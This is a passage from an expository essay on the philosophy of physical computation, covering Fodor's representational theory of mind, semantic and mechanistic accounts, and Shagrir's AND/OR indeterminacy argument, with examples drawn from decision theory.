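The drawback is that almost any physical system computes something from some perspective. Dewhurst accepts this limited pancomputationalism and concludes that computing can't be what distinguishes minds from other things. Whether an output is a mistake also depends on the perspective. Someone studying how a faulty calculator's circuits behave can treat 7337 as an output like any other, and it is wrong only from the perspective of someone who wants a sum. Coelho Mollo, in *Against computational perspectivalism*, maintains that an electronic calculator is supposed to perform certain operations on the inputs we give it. If Dewhurst is right, two agents who study the same twin from different perspectives could disagree about whether her defections when tired are mistakes without either being wrong.

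### Does the mind need this kind of description?

In *Gualtiero Piccinini's Physical Computation*, a review of the 2015 book, Rescorla raises a doubt that applies to all these versions. He grants that descriptions like Piccinini's are central to computer science, where they help people design and build machines, but he doesn't think they are evidently valuable for studying the mind. He regards medium independence as the crucial notion.

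Suppose a woman cooperates with her twin. A psychologist might explain her choice by her beliefs about the twin, and a neuroscientist by the activity of her neurons. It isn't clear what a third description would add if it left out both her beliefs and her neurons.

Fuentes gives one reason to want a mechanistic description. Some neuroscientists look for a small set of operations that occur in many parts of the brain, and they leave out biological detail so that the same operations can explain many different abilities. A decision theorist has another reason. She can't compare a person with a computer program neuron by neuron, and if she also declines to compare what their states mean, a mechanistic description may be the only basis for comparison left.

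### Which of two functions does a mechanism compute?

Suppose two people agree about the parts and wiring of a circuit but attribute different functions to it. Piccinini holds that they may only have labelled its digits differently, with one writing the higher voltage as 1 and the other as 0. He calls such descriptions "notational variants" and says they attribute the same computation to the mechanism.

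They may instead have identified different computations, both of which the mechanism implements. Harbecke and Shagrir (2019) quote a passage in which Piccinini allows for this and asks which of the computations is explanatory in a given context. He answers it by looking at how the mechanism interacts with its surroundings. For example, he thinks a component is a memory register because of what it contributes to the machine containing it. To find which function explains a circuit's role, one would therefore examine what the rest of the machine sends to the circuit and does with its output. Harbecke and Shagrir agree that context helps determine what a system computes, but deny that a full computational explanation has to specify the causal interaction between the system and its context.

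## Why did Fodor hold that there is no computation without representation?

A system's surroundings may also matter because its states stand for things in them. A voltage in a shop's till stands for a price, and activity in someone's brain may stand for a face. On a *semantic account*, either a system computes only if its states represent something, or what they represent helps determine which computation it performs. In *The Mind-Body Problem* (1981), a *Scientific American* article, the philosopher Jerry Fodor gave such accounts their slogan, "no computation without representation". He described a computation as a causal chain of states in which each link is an operation on meaningful formulas. So if the nervous system is a computer, we should ask what code it uses and what its symbols mean.

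### Sentences in the head

Fodor had already argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that people think in an inner language, known as Mentalese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, he argued that the best psychological theories of the time postulated such a language, and that this is a good reason to believe it exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* lists two features that make a system of representations language-like. It has a *combinatorial syntax*, meaning it builds complex symbols from simpler ones, as English builds sentences from words. It also has a *compositional semantics*, meaning a complex symbol's meaning depends on the meanings of its parts and their arrangement.

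Fodor's *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980) distinguishes two theories. On the *representational theory of mind*, a person who thinks that Marvin is melancholy has a certain relation to an inner symbol that means that Marvin is melancholy. A person who hopes that Marvin is melancholy has a different relation to the same symbol. The *computational theory of mind* adds that mental processes respond only to the form of these symbols, a claim Fodor calls the *formality condition*. He admits that he can't define form precisely, but he says an operation is formal if one can specify it without mentioning semantic properties such as truth, reference and meaning. Rotating a mental picture is formal in this sense, although a picture has no obvious grammar.

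One of Fodor's examples from 1981 shows how form and meaning run in parallel. Someone who believes that everyone in a room is tall, and that John is in the room, will probably come to believe that John is tall. Suppose her Mentalese contains the first two strings below, and one of her mental processes follows the rule "given ALL X Y and X Z, write Y Z".

| String | What the process does | What the string means |
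|---|---|---|
| ALL ROOM TALL | Finds ALL followed by two words | Everyone in the room is tall |
| ROOM JOHN | Finds the first of those words, followed by another | John is in the room |
| TALL JOHN | Writes the two words that are left | John is tall |

The process only compares shapes, so it would work just as well if the words were squiggles. But if the first two strings are true, the third is too.

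Not every formal rule has this property. A process could follow the rule "given ALL X Y and Y Z, write X Z". From ALL ROOM TALL and TALL JOHN it would write ROOM JOHN, which is false if John is a tall man standing in the street. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* uses the name "Computational Account of Reasoning" for the view that reasoning manipulates meaningful symbols while responding only to their syntax. This view can explain *good* reasoning only if the mind contains mostly rules that preserve truth.

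Fodor uses the parallel to explain how thoughts cause behaviour. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta, who was his mother, and he courted her because he thought of her as Jocasta. He would have behaved differently if he had thought of her as his mother. The woman is the same either way, so a psychologist can't explain the difference just by saying whom he was thinking about. Fodor's explanation is that the two ways of thinking about her involve inner symbols that differ in form and so can have different effects. He proposes that, with some exceptions, two thoughts differ in content only if their symbols differ in form.

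### What a formal process can't detect

The computer scientist Terry Winograd wrote a program that arranged imaginary toy blocks, reported where they were and discussed its plans in something like English. The programmer had set up the computer's memory to contain what it would have contained if the blocks had existed. Fodor calls the program "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot" and says that all its beliefs were false, but that this made no difference to its operations.

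A predictor in Newcomb's problem may run a simulation that is in much the same position. The simulated agent believes there are two boxes in front of her, but there are none. If the truth of a belief helped determine which computation was running, the predictor couldn't run the agent's algorithm without building real boxes. The formality condition avoids this result.

Fodor also suspects that mental processes *have to* be formal, though he says he is unsure how the argument should go. Suppose someone tells a friend to take an umbrella if it is raining, whether or not she believes it is. The best the friend can do is take one when she believes it is raining. She can check that belief against other evidence, but then she relies on further beliefs. The formula for functional decision theory has a similar restriction, because it takes the agent's observations as an input, not the facts themselves.

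### Two claims about representation

People often confuse the claim that nothing computes unless its states represent something with the claim that what those states represent helps determine which computation the system performs. A philosopher could accept the first and reject the second. She might think that the voltages in a till must represent something for the till to compute, but that the till performs the same computation whether they represent prices or weights.

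Fodor's slogan means that computing requires representations. His theory of mind doesn't need the further claim that content determines which computation a system performs, and the formality condition counts against that claim. In the 1980 paper, he describes a machine that, when asked which National League pitcher had won the most games since Dizzy Dean, types "Robin Roberts, who won 28". The programmer may interpret this as a statement about Roberts, but the machine has no access to the interpretation, and Fodor says that its computations are "in no way affected by it".

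To explain thinking, Fodor needs only the computations that make up thinking to operate on meaningful symbols, so his slogan is stronger than necessary. People could still think in Mentalese if some machine elsewhere computed with meaningless marks.

The baseball machine is also an awkward case for the slogan, because Fodor denies that the machine refers to Roberts. Either it isn't computing, which is hard to believe, or its symbols represent something in a weaker sense. They might represent letters or places in its memory, or they might represent Roberts only because the programmer says they do. If that is enough for representation, a machine can easily meet the slogan's requirement.

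### Doing without meaning

If mental processes respond only to form, it is unclear why psychologists should mention meaning at all. Devitt (1991) begins *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways* with a version of this problem, which he calls "Stich's Puzzle" after the philosopher Stephen Stich.

Stich answered that psychologists shouldn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to him a purely *syntactic* account of computation, which keeps the sentence-like structures but doesn't require them to mean anything. On this account, a physical system contains such structures if its behaviourally relevant states map onto syntactic types, which a grammar builds from a finite stock of primitive ones, and if a theory about the formal relations between those types explains its behaviour. In the inference about John, the theory would mention the shapes ROOM and TALL but not rooms or tallness.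 Critics doubt that anyone can say what makes two physical states the same primitive symbol without appealing to what they mean. They add that computers can also manipulate plain sequences of letters, which don't have the structure of sentences.

Piccinini also wants to leave meaning out of the account of computation, but without requiring syntax. He points out that a computer can put meaningless strings of letters in alphabetical order, and that one can define a Turing machine that manipulates meaningless symbols in meaningless ways. A defender of the slogan could reply that although the strings XQJ and BZK mean nothing, their parts mean something. Many computers store B as 66 and X as 88 and sort strings by comparing such codes, so the stored states may stand for letters or numbers. Piccinini could answer, as he does about the adder, that the computer operates on the strings themselves.

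Another objection is that the computational theory of mind took its notion of computation from computability theory and computer science, and neither seems to presuppose representation. The point about computability theory is weak, because the theory is about abstract computations. It doesn't cover causes, mechanisms or purposes either, and every account of physical computation has to add something to it. Computer science is better evidence, because computer scientists work with physical machines.

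Piccinini also argues that semantic accounts may depend on a non-semantic one. Painting a picture and recording a speech both manipulate representations, but few people would call them computations. To exclude them, a semantic theorist has to say how computers manipulate representations differently, and that difference may not involve meaning. Fodor could accept this, since he describes computational processes by their sensitivity to syntax. For him, a computation needs both the right kind of process and meaningful symbols. A critic can still ask what the symbols' meaning adds once the process is of the right kind.

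### Water and twater

Meaning might help determine which computation a system performs. Philosophers who think it does disagree about which contents matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two physically identical systems, A and B. A produces a symbol when it is near water, thinks about water or plans to do something with water. B produces a physically identical symbol in the corresponding situations, but its surroundings contain *twater*, a different substance that seems just like water. A's symbol appears to stand for water and B's for twater.

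*Externalists*, such as Tyler Burge, identify computational states partly by what they stand for in the world, so they hold that A and B are in different computational states. *Internalists*, such as Gabriel Segal, identify them using only *narrow* contents, which depend only on the system's intrinsic properties. Physical duplicates share all their intrinsic properties, so internalists hold that A and B are in the same state.

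The example comes from Putnam, and Fodor discusses a version set on a planet called Yon, where everyone in Boston has an exact duplicate. He thinks that psychologists who want to explain behaviour should ignore the difference between water and its counterpart on Yon. One practical reason he gives is that a science of how thoughts relate to their objects would have to describe those objects in terms that occur in scientific laws. It would have to describe salt perhaps as "NaCl", but not as "what Granny likes with her herring". Psychologists would therefore have to wait for the other sciences to describe everything that people can think about, and Fodor suggests that they would wait for ever.

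A functional decision theorist has even less reason to distinguish algorithms by what an agent's thoughts are about. Suppose an agent in Boston plays the prisoner's dilemma with her duplicate on Yon, and both think about a glass of water while they deliberate. They will press the same button, even if chemists later find different liquids in the glasses. If the agent decided that this difference meant they were running different algorithms, she would defect, her duplicate would too, and each would get $1,000 instead of $1,000,000.

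Fodor's discussion of two men called Misha and Sam raises a similar problem without a second planet. Each of them thinks "I'm ill". The thoughts have the same form, but one may be true and the other false, because "I" stands for a different man in each. Fodor recommends classifying beliefs in two ways. He says we need one classification on which the men have the same belief, because we want to explain why they behave alike, and another on which their beliefs differ, because a single belief can't be both true and false.

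Twins in a prisoner's dilemma are in the same position as Misha and Sam. Each thinks "I want the money" and "my twin is in the other room", but the words refer to different people and rooms for each twin. If every difference in reference changed the computation, no two agents who thought about themselves could run the same algorithm. An externalist can avoid this by counting only some differences in reference, but she then has to say which ones.

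### Where does content come from?

Semantic accounts also need to explain why a physical state represents anything. Fodor attributes to David Hume an old theory that ideas represent things by resembling them. He objects in the 1981 article that a picture of John being tall also shows whether he is sitting or standing, so it resembles a sitting man as much as a tall one. The picture alone can't make the thought about John's height rather than his posture.

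Fodor preferred the idea that a symbol gets its content from its causal role. For example, the belief that John is tall normally results from seeing him in conditions that reveal his height. It leads people to say "John is tall", and it both causes and results from other beliefs, such as the belief that somebody is tall. He conceded that no philosopher could yet say exactly how such a role determines a content. *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* (Brook and Stainton 1997) discusses his later attempt, in *The Elm and the Expert*, to combine computation with the view that content consists only of causal or lawlike relations between brain states and the world.

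These are *naturalistic* theories because they explain content without assuming that anything already has it. Other philosophers accept that contents are real but deny that anyone can explain them in other terms. *Instrumentalists*, such as Daniel Dennett, think we ascribe contents to a system only because it helps us predict and explain what the system does.

A calculator's only content may be what its users interpret it as having, but this can't be true of every mind. Piccinini points out that if a system computed only because a mind outside it interpreted it, a computational theory of mind would lead to an infinite regress, since each interpreter's mind would need another interpreter.

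Whether a semantic account excludes any physical system from computing also depends on what gives states their content. If a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with, then the temperature of a rock in the morning sun represents the height of the sun, because the two correlate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how this view can lead to pancomputationalism. If every physical state carries information, whatever carries information is a representation, and manipulating representations is enough for computing, then everything computes. The rock's temperature also correlates with the time of day and the length of the shadows, so correlation alone wouldn't settle which of these it represents.

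Letting observers assign content freely has the same effect. If the molecules in a wall stand for letters whenever an observer decides to read them that way, requiring representation doesn't rule out that the wall is running WordStar. A semantic account therefore restricts which systems implement a computation only if representation requires more than correlation and doesn't depend on how an observer chooses to interpret the system.

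The stock market that matched an agent's deliberation shows why both conditions matter. A fall in the price of wheat may well represent a good harvest, so a decision theorist who required only that the market's states represent something would have to keep the market on her list of possible instances. If content also fixes the computation, she can remove it because no price stands for "cooperate", unless anyone is free to interpret a price that way.

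### Egan's mathematical contents

Frances Egan keeps content in the account of computation but avoids the trouble with twater. She thinks the contents that identify a computation are *mathematical*. In one animal, a circuit that adds up a rate over time might turn a speed of 2 metres per second, kept up for 3 seconds, into a distance of 6 metres. In another, it might turn a flow of 2 litres per second into a volume of 6 litres over the same 3 seconds. The circuits represent different things in the world, but on Egan's view they perform the same computation because both compute an integral. Physical duplicates share their mathematical contents, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts her as a kind of internalist.

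Shagrir's *On Egan's Conception of Computation* discusses the version of Egan's account in her 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation*. Egan uses two mappings. A *realization function* groups physical states into vehicles, such as digits, and an *interpretation function* pairs the vehicles with mathematical values. In the book, she says that computational structures are "as real as written texts, maps and so on". She treats contents such as distances and volumes as a *gloss* that is not part of the computational theory. Mathematical content is part of the theory, and it characterises the causal organisation that gives a system the ability a scientist wants to explain.

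It is debatable whether Egan's account is still semantic. The encyclopedia discusses it as a semantic account because the vehicles have contents. But Shagrir reports that Egan calls computational theories formal partly because they are non-semantic, meaning that they take no account of what the states represent in the world. Numbers are also unusual contents because they can't cause anything. Water can cause a symbol to appear in someone's head, but a causal theory of content can't explain how a voltage comes to stand for the number 6, so a theorist has to pair them. Mathematical content then restricts implementation only as much as the rules for acceptable pairings do, which makes Egan's account look rather like a restricted mapping account.

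Egan's view suits functional decision theory in one way. The theory's formula takes a probability distribution and a graph as inputs, and both are mathematical objects, so an agent and her duplicate on Yon can compute the same function even if one is thinking about water and the other about twater. But the agent still needs to know which mathematical function a device computes. Egan dismisses deviant pairings because they don't explain anything. Shagrir replies that two pairings of the same device can each explain something, depending on what the device is connected to, and that Egan has not yet said what decides between them.

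## Can one device compute AND and OR at once?

Shagrir's dispute with Egan is partly about circuits so simple that everyone agrees how they behave, and the only question is what they compute. An AND gate returns 1 only when both its inputs are 1, while an OR gate returns 1 when at least one input is 1. Shagrir describes a circuit that appears to be both an AND gate and an OR gate.

The circuit has two input wires and one output wire, and it responds to three ranges of voltage: low (0 to 3 volts), middle (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). The output is high if both inputs are high, and low if both are low. For any other pair of inputs, the output is in the middle range.

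To use the circuit for binary digits, someone has to assign each of the three ranges to 0 or 1. She can count the middle range as 0, like the low one, or as 1, like the high one. The last two columns show the input and output digits under each choice.

| Input 1 (volts) | Input 2 (volts) | Output (volts) | Middle counted as 0 | Middle counted as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–10 | 7–10 | 7–10 | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
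| 7–10 | 4–6 | 4–6 | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 7–10 | 0–3 | 4–6 | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 4–6 | 7–10 | 4–6 | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 4–6 | 4–6 | 4–6 | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 4–6 | 0–3 | 4–6 | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 0–3 | 7–10 | 4–6 | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 0–3 | 4–6 | 4–6 | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 0–3 | 0–3 | 0–3 | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If the middle range counts as 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the circuit is an AND gate. If the middle range counts as 1, the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so the circuit is an OR gate. The two readings give different outputs in seven of the nine rows. Shagrir calls this *simultaneous implementation* because one system implements two automata at the same time, in the same place and with the same physical properties.

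### Larger circuits

Shagrir builds bigger devices out of such gates. A second circuit uses the same three ranges, but its output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and in the middle range otherwise. Counting the middle range as 1 makes this an OR gate too. Counting it as 0 makes it an *exclusive-or* (XOR) gate, which returns 1 only when exactly one input is 1.

An AND gate and an XOR gate side by side form a half-adder. If both circuits receive two high voltages, the AND/OR circuit returns a high voltage and the XOR/OR circuit returns a middle one. If the middle range counts as 0, the output is 10, which is binary for 2, so the pair adds 1 and 1. If the middle range counts as 1, the output digits are 1 and 1, and the pair is two OR gates.

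Another of his circuits has a high output if both inputs are high, a low output if at least one is low, and otherwise a middle output. It is an AND gate whether the middle range counts as 0 or as 1. But if both inputs are in the middle range, so is the output, and the circuit has turned 0 and 0 into 0 on the first grouping, or 1 and 1 into 1 on the second. Two people can therefore agree that a device computes AND and still disagree about which answer it has just given. That would be awkward for a decision theorist if the answers stood for "defect" and "cooperate".

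Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, in *The indeterminacy of computation*, conclude that a system's physical dynamics don't determine which function it computes, except in special cases. According to Shagrir, they proved that the differences between the possible functions are extremely unlikely to disappear in a large network once a function involves five or more such gates, even though differently built circuits can be logically equivalent. They also think their result lends some support to the idea that one neural structure can perform several cognitive functions.

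### Grouping and labelling

Papayannopoulos and colleagues call the problem about the middle range *functional indeterminacy*. It concerns how to group physical states. *Interpretative indeterminacy* concerns what each group stands for, so it can remain even when everyone agrees on the groups. MacAskill's reversed-sign calculator is an example of this second kind.

An ordinary gate with only two ranges can be indeterminate in this way. Suppose its output is high only when both inputs are high. If high stands for 1, it is an AND gate. If high stands for 0, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so it is an OR gate.

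Regrouping can change a gate's function in ways that swapping the labels can't. An OR gate returns 1 for three of the four pairs of digits and an AND gate for only one, so swapping 0 and 1 throughout can turn either into the other. An XOR gate returns 1 for two pairs and 0 for two. Swapping the labels leaves two of each, so it can't turn XOR into OR. The indeterminacy of the circuit that is both XOR and OR therefore comes from grouping alone.

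Labelling also affects which arithmetic operation a device computes. A device that adds returns 5 when given 2 and 3. If each number n on its dials stands for 2ⁿ instead, the inputs stand for 4 and 8, the output stands for 32, and the device has multiplied. Slide rules work this way. Sliding one ruler along another adds two lengths, but the scales are logarithmic, so the user reads off a product.

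Both kinds of indeterminacy have an extreme form. If people may group states however they like, they can argue, as Putnam did, that a rock runs every automaton. If they may label states however they like, they can describe a very simple machine as solving a problem that no Turing machine can solve, since the labels can contain the answers.

The causal and counterfactual restrictions that excluded the rock remove neither kind of indeterminacy from the gates, because the voltages depend on one another in the same way however anyone groups or labels them. In the three-level circuit, the input voltages cause the output voltage, and the table holds even for inputs that the circuit may never receive. A similarity restriction doesn't help either, because each digit stands for neighbouring voltages. The circuit also satisfies Chalmers's rule about separate parts, because each wire carries its own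 digit.

Papayannopoulos and colleagues report that Chalmers accepts this result. He thinks some systems perform more than one computation and doesn't find this alarming. Shagrir's claim is much weaker than Putnam's, since the circuit implements AND and OR but not every automaton.

### The master argument

Shagrir uses simultaneous implementation to defend a semantic account of computation. What he calls his *master argument* runs roughly as follows:

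1. A physical system may implement several automata at the same time.
2. When people classify systems by what they compute, they may count one of these automata in one context and a different one in another.
3. So something must determine which automaton counts in a given context.
4. What determines this is, at least in part, what the system's states represent.
5. Therefore what a system's states represent helps determine which computation it performs.

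The argument relies on a distinction between implementing and computing. Shagrir thinks the three-level circuit implements both AND and OR, regardless of how anyone uses it or what, if anything, it represents. But he thinks computing requires more than implementing, and that a device typically computes only one of the functions it implements.

Shagrir supports the second premise by comparing two people who are adding, one with the pair of three-level circuits and the other with an ordinary half-adder. He thinks we would say that their machines perform the same computation, even though the pair of circuits could also serve as two OR gates. If the first person later used the pair for a task that needed two OR gates, we would no longer say that the machines were doing the same thing.

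Chalmers could agree about what people would say and still reject the premise. Perhaps the first machine always performs both computations, and its owner mentions whichever one she is using. Shagrir considers a similar objection, that a physicist can classify a wooden bar and a metal bar together because they have the same temperature, without needing some further fact to pick out temperature from their other properties. Shagrir answers that two bars at the same temperature always belong to the same temperature class, whereas two machines that implement the same automaton may still count as computing different things. But this assumes that changing a machine's task changes what it computes, which Chalmers doesn't have to accept.

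Shagrir bases the fourth premise on the fact that the voltages are the same in every context, so they can't determine which automaton counts. He proposes that their content, or what they represent, determines it. Suppose the circuit is part of a sensor. If low and middle voltages represent apples and high voltages represent oranges, the circuit computes AND. If low voltages represent apples and both middle and high voltages represent oranges, it computes OR.

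Which function the circuit computes depends on which voltages have the same content. If the sensor responded to green and red things instead of apples and oranges, and the voltages were grouped the same way, the circuit would compute the same function. Shagrir's position is therefore between Burge's and Egan's. Swapping water for twater doesn't change the computation, because states that had the same content as each other still do. But a change of content that regroups the states does change it.

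This is compatible with Fodor's view that computational processes respond only to form, because the circuit would behave the same way if its voltages represented nothing. Shagrir claims that content affects how we should classify the process, but not how the process runs. *From computational indeterminacy to the causal relevance of mental content* (2026) uses the same phenomenon to develop the bolder view that content can be causally relevant even if computation is insensitive to it.

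Content doesn't always determine what a system computes. In *In defense of the semantic view of computation* (2018), Shagrir considers systems in which the automata differ only in internal states without content, and he accepts that what such a system computes is "truly" indeterminate. Copeland and Shagrir (2026), in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, reserve the word "indeterminacy" for cases like this, where no fact determines which of several functions a system computes.

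### A more basic computation

Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo reject the second premise. They think the circuit performs a single computation more basic than either AND or OR, so nobody has to choose between the two.

Dewhurst thinks the first three columns of the table describe this computation, by showing which voltage ranges the circuit distinguishes and how it responds to them. Coelho Mollo objects that this ties the computation to particular voltages, so that a circuit made of something else couldn't perform it. He replaces the ranges with letters. If A is high, B middle and C low, the circuit returns A for two As, C for two Cs and B for every other pair. On his account, any device whose three kinds of state combine this way performs the same computation.

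On this view, the circuit computes a function with three values, not AND or OR. Coelho Mollo and Dewhurst allow that people can also describe the circuit in logical terms, and that such a description may depend on what the circuit's states represent, but they deny that it describes what the circuit computes. They treat ordinary two-level gates in the same way, since which state is 1 and which is 0 isn't part of the basic computation. They therefore avoid both kinds of indeterminacy, but on their view no device computes a logical function.

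Anderson and Piccinini's robust mapping account seems to support them on grouping. It requires a physical state to be exactly as informative about the computation as the digit it stands for. If the middle range counts as 0, an output of 0 could have come from three pairs of input digits. But a low output voltage could only have come from two 0s. The voltage gives more information than the digit, so the AND reading fails. The OR reading fails too, because a high output voltage shows that both inputs were 1. Only the three-valued reading passes.

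Shagrir thinks that the more basic computation is too fine-grained. Suppose a factory's sensors all do their job by computing AND, and an engineer discovers that only some of them have a middle range. Shagrir expects that we would still say they all perform the same computation, but Coelho Mollo and Dewhurst have to deny this. On their view, a circuit that responds differently to voltages below 1 volt and voltages between 1.5 and 3 volts performs yet another computation, because it has a fourth kind of state. Perhaps no two analog devices would ever compute the same thing, since their states vary continuously.

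Coelho Mollo accepts that a circuit with two kinds of state is never computationally equivalent to one with three, and thinks this is the right result because the circuit with three can do more. Dewhurst calls the problem serious and is unsure how a mechanist should respond. He suggests letting experts decide which properties matter to what they are explaining, as a physicist does when she treats a wooden bar and a metal bar alike because they have the same temperature.

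Shagrir replies with a dilemma. If the basic structure is a device's only computational property, the experts have nothing to choose from. If they can choose AND from several computational properties, they are counting one of the implemented automata and ignoring the others, as the second premise of the master argument describes. Some versions of the view leave AND available to choose. One identifies the computation with the most complex automaton that the device implements, and another, suggested by Marcin Miłkowski, identifies it with the whole set of implemented automata.

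Scientific practice also counts against denying that devices compute logical functions. We explain why a half-adder adds by saying that it consists of an AND gate and an XOR gate, and neuroscientists explain how a network controls the eyes by saying that it computes an integral. These explanations hold whether or not the parts have extra states that play no role. Coelho Mollo could say that they are useful but not computational. But then "computation" would refer to something that scientists who give computational explanations rarely mention. A functional decision theorist would have the same complaint, because twins who chose by the same rule would not share a computation if one of them had an unused range of voltages.

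### Looking outside the circuit

Piccinini accepts that a device can compute AND in one context and OR in another, depending on facts outside the device. On his view, these facts concern the device's wider function in the surrounding system and need not involve representation. The relevant surroundings may extend only as far as the keyboard and display in an artificial computer, or the sense organs and muscles in an animal. So unlike Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo, Piccinini can say that the three-level circuit computes a logical function. Some philosophers call this position *externalism without content*.

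Suppose the circuit controls a robot arm, which moves when the output voltage is high and stays still when it is low or in the middle. Low and middle voltages then have the same effect, so the circuit computes AND.

Shagrir replies that this depends on what counts as a movement. Closer inspection might show that middle voltages move the arm a little and high voltages move it a lot. If "movement" means a large movement, the circuit still computes AND. If it includes small movements, the circuit computes OR. So how we group the voltages now depends on how we group the movements.

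Looking further out may not settle the question either. If only a large movement brought the arm to an apple, we would have a reason to ignore small ones, but a small movement might bring it to a small apple. Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker argue that looking further out leads to an infinite regress, and they think the system's fundamental physics must determine what it computes. Shagrir, more cautiously, allows that some account of wider functions might remove every case of indeterminacy, but says nobody has shown this yet.

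In his discussion of Egan's book, Shagrir notes that some mechanists now appeal to facts about the wider environment. Evolutionary history could provide such facts. Suppose a small predator has the three-level circuit in its head. If its ancestors survived because large movements caught prey, while small movements achieved nothing, the circuit's function is to compute AND. If small movements had also caught prey, its function would be to compute OR. Nothing in the animal has to represent prey for this to be true. But if large movements caught prey and small ones avoided enemies, the circuit might have both functions.

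In the prisoner's dilemma, the circuit's surroundings usually settle how to group its voltages. Suppose the circuit's output wire controls the "cooperate" button of a machine playing against an agent. A middle voltage might press the button only halfway, but the experimenter's equipment either registers the press or doesn't, and the money depends on which. If it doesn't register a half-press, the circuit affects the payoffs as an AND gate would, whatever its voltages represent.

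Content may also face the difficulty that Shagrir raises for functions. Suppose that middle voltages represent oranges. Something has to make this true. If that is what causes the voltages or what they are for, we could use the same facts to group the voltages directly, without mentioning content. If these facts leave the grouping open, they presumably leave the content open too.

Shagrir answers that if functions and contents always select the same automaton, the functions may explain what content is, and content still determines the computation. The disagreement then looks partly verbal, since both sides would group the voltages in the same way for the same reasons.

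Shagrir also considers a case in which functions and contents conflict. Middle and high outputs represent oranges, but only high outputs move the arm. We need OR to explain how the system sorts apples from oranges, but we may need AND to explain when the arm moves. In an argument he describes as brief and tentative, Shagrir says content should determine what the system computes, because scientists use computational theories to explain tasks such as sorting. But AND might explain the movement just as well as OR explains the sorting, so the example also fits the view that the circuit computes both.

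Other philosophers don't look for one answer that applies everywhere. Papayannopoulos and colleagues report that Jonny Lee thinks basic structure, wider functions and content may each support its own way of classifying computations, and that which one we use depends partly on our interests. Shagrir lists Schweizer and Curtis-Trudel among those who appeal to an explanatory perspective.

A working scientist may not need to settle the philosophical question. In *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue that she can choose among computational descriptions as she chooses among physical hypotheses when the evidence fits several of them. This would make her choice of AND or OR rational, but it wouldn't by itself show that only one of the descriptions is true.

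### Does content settle the labels?

Shagrir's example against Egan concerns labelling. It uses an ordinary two-level gate whose output is high when at least one input is high. Two sensors, on the left and right of a robot's grasping surface, feed the gate, which controls the arm.

In one arrangement, contact with an object raises the voltage on a sensor's wire, and a high output moves the arm. The arm then moves if an object touches either side, which OR seems to explain. In the other, contact lowers the voltage, and a low output moves the arm. The output is low only when both inputs are low, so the arm moves only if objects touch both sides, which AND seems to explain. The gate is the same in both arrangements. Shagrir attributes the difference to what its voltages represent, since high voltages represent contact in the first arrangement and low voltages do in the second.

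In her *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan answers that the difference lies in how the sensors affect the voltages and how the gate responds. Someone who knows these causal facts can explain all the arm's movements. The same facts may make it natural to describe the voltages as representing contact, but Egan regards that description as a gloss that explains nothing further. Once we specify how the gate behaves at each voltage, she sees nothing indeterminate about what it computes.

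Egan seems right that the wiring explains what the arm does. But the wiring alone doesn't determine whether to call the gate AND or OR, and content may not either. When high voltages represent contact, low voltages represent a clear side. One engineer may call the gate OR because the arm moves if there is contact on the left *or* the right, while another may call it AND because the arm stays still only if the left *and* the right are clear. Neither is mistaken, and they agree about the wiring and what every voltage represents. For simple gates, at least, this supports Piccinini's view that swapping the labels produces a notational variant of the same computation.

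It also shows that grouping the voltages and labelling the groups need different treatment. Shagrir could settle the grouping by asking which voltages had the same content. That can't settle the labels, because the voltages fall into the same two groups no matter which group we call 1.

### Computing as modelling

The master argument is about which computation a system performs. Shagrir's account of what makes something a computing system in the first place starts from the idea that computers *model* things. Suppose g is the function from a system's physical inputs to its physical outputs. On Shagrir's account, the system computes if and only if it meets three conditions:

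1. *Mirroring.* The function g matches a relation R in some other domain, called the target. That is, g takes input x to output y exactly when R holds between the things in the target that are paired with x and y. The function and the relation then share a mathematical form, f.
2. *Implementing.* The process that turns the inputs into outputs implements a formalism, such as an automaton or a network, whose input-output function is f.
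3. *Representing.* The inputs and outputs represent the things in the target that they are paired with.

A till meets these conditions. It turns strings of digits into other strings by addition, and addition also relates the prices of the goods to the bill. Shagrir takes the example from Marr, who points out that the shop's rules for charging customers have the same properties as addition. Buying nothing costs nothing, and the order of the goods makes no difference to the total.

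Shagrir's main example from neuroscience is the *neural integrator*, a network in the brainstem that helps control the eyes. When a woman turns her head to the right, her eyes turn to the left at the same speed, which keeps the scene still on her retinas. Organs behind her ears detect how fast her head is turning. But to hold her eyes in the right place, her eye muscles also need a position signal, which the neural integrator produces from the velocity signal.

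Integration relates eye velocity to eye position, as it relates speed to distance in Egan's example. If her eyes turn at 30 degrees per second for half a second, they move through 15 degrees. The network integrates nerve signals in the same way. Its inputs represent eye velocity, and it adds them up over time to produce outputs that represent eye position. Here g is the function from incoming to outgoing signals, R is the relation between eye velocity and eye position, and f is integration, the form that g and R share.

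The example shows how implementation differs from modelling. The network implements a mathematical function but represents the woman's eyes, and nothing in it has to represent numbers. This is another difference from Egan, who holds that the contents a computational theory needs are mathematical.

The resemblance between the network and the eyes probably goes further. People can hold their eyes still for dozens of seconds in complete darkness, so something must keep a record of where the eyes are. Researchers think the integrator does this. Each eye position has its own steady pattern of activity in the network, and patterns that are further apart correspond to positions that are further apart. The record isn't perfect, and in the dark the eyes drift slowly, usually by less than one degree per second. Shagrir doesn't require this much resemblance for a system to compute, since many systems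 match their targets only in inputs and outputs.

### What the account excludes

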